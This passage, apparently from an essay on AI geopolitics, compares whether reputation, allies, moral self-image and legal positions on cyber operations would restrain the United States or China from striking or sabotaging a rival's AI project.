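Reputation may restrain a Chinese leader more than an American president, because the Chinese leader can stay in office longer. An American president in a second term has at most four years left, whereas China removed its presidential term limits in 2018. On Brewster's account, a secure Chinese leader therefore has more reason to care about reputational damage that arrives in ten years. This difference disappears if both leaders think superintelligence will decide everything within two years.

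Allies have more to withhold from Washington. The United States depends on foreign bases and foreign suppliers of AI hardware. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, and both signed the Paris Call. Their objections might not stop a president determined to strike, but they could make the attack a poor way to protect America's lead. China has fewer allies to lose, but it would have more reason to worry about driving its neighbours closer to the United States, the reaction Blandford expects when a state looks dangerous.

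Moral self-image is harder to compare. American leaders can draw on the memory of Pearl Harbor to argue against a surprise attack. China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which may encourage its officials to think of their country as one that does not start wars. But a government can attack another country and keep that image of itself by saying the other side started the fight. When China invaded Vietnam in 1979, it called the invasion a counterattack in self-defence.

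The two countries have also taken different legal positions on cyber operations. The United States has avoided saying that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace, so its lawyers have less ground to object to an American intrusion into a Chinese laboratory, or to a Chinese intrusion into an American one. President Xi has said since 2015 that no state should engage in or support cyber activities that harm another's national security, so China could hardly claim a legal right to sabotage an American AI project. China could still sabotage one and deny it, as it denied stealing the background records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office.
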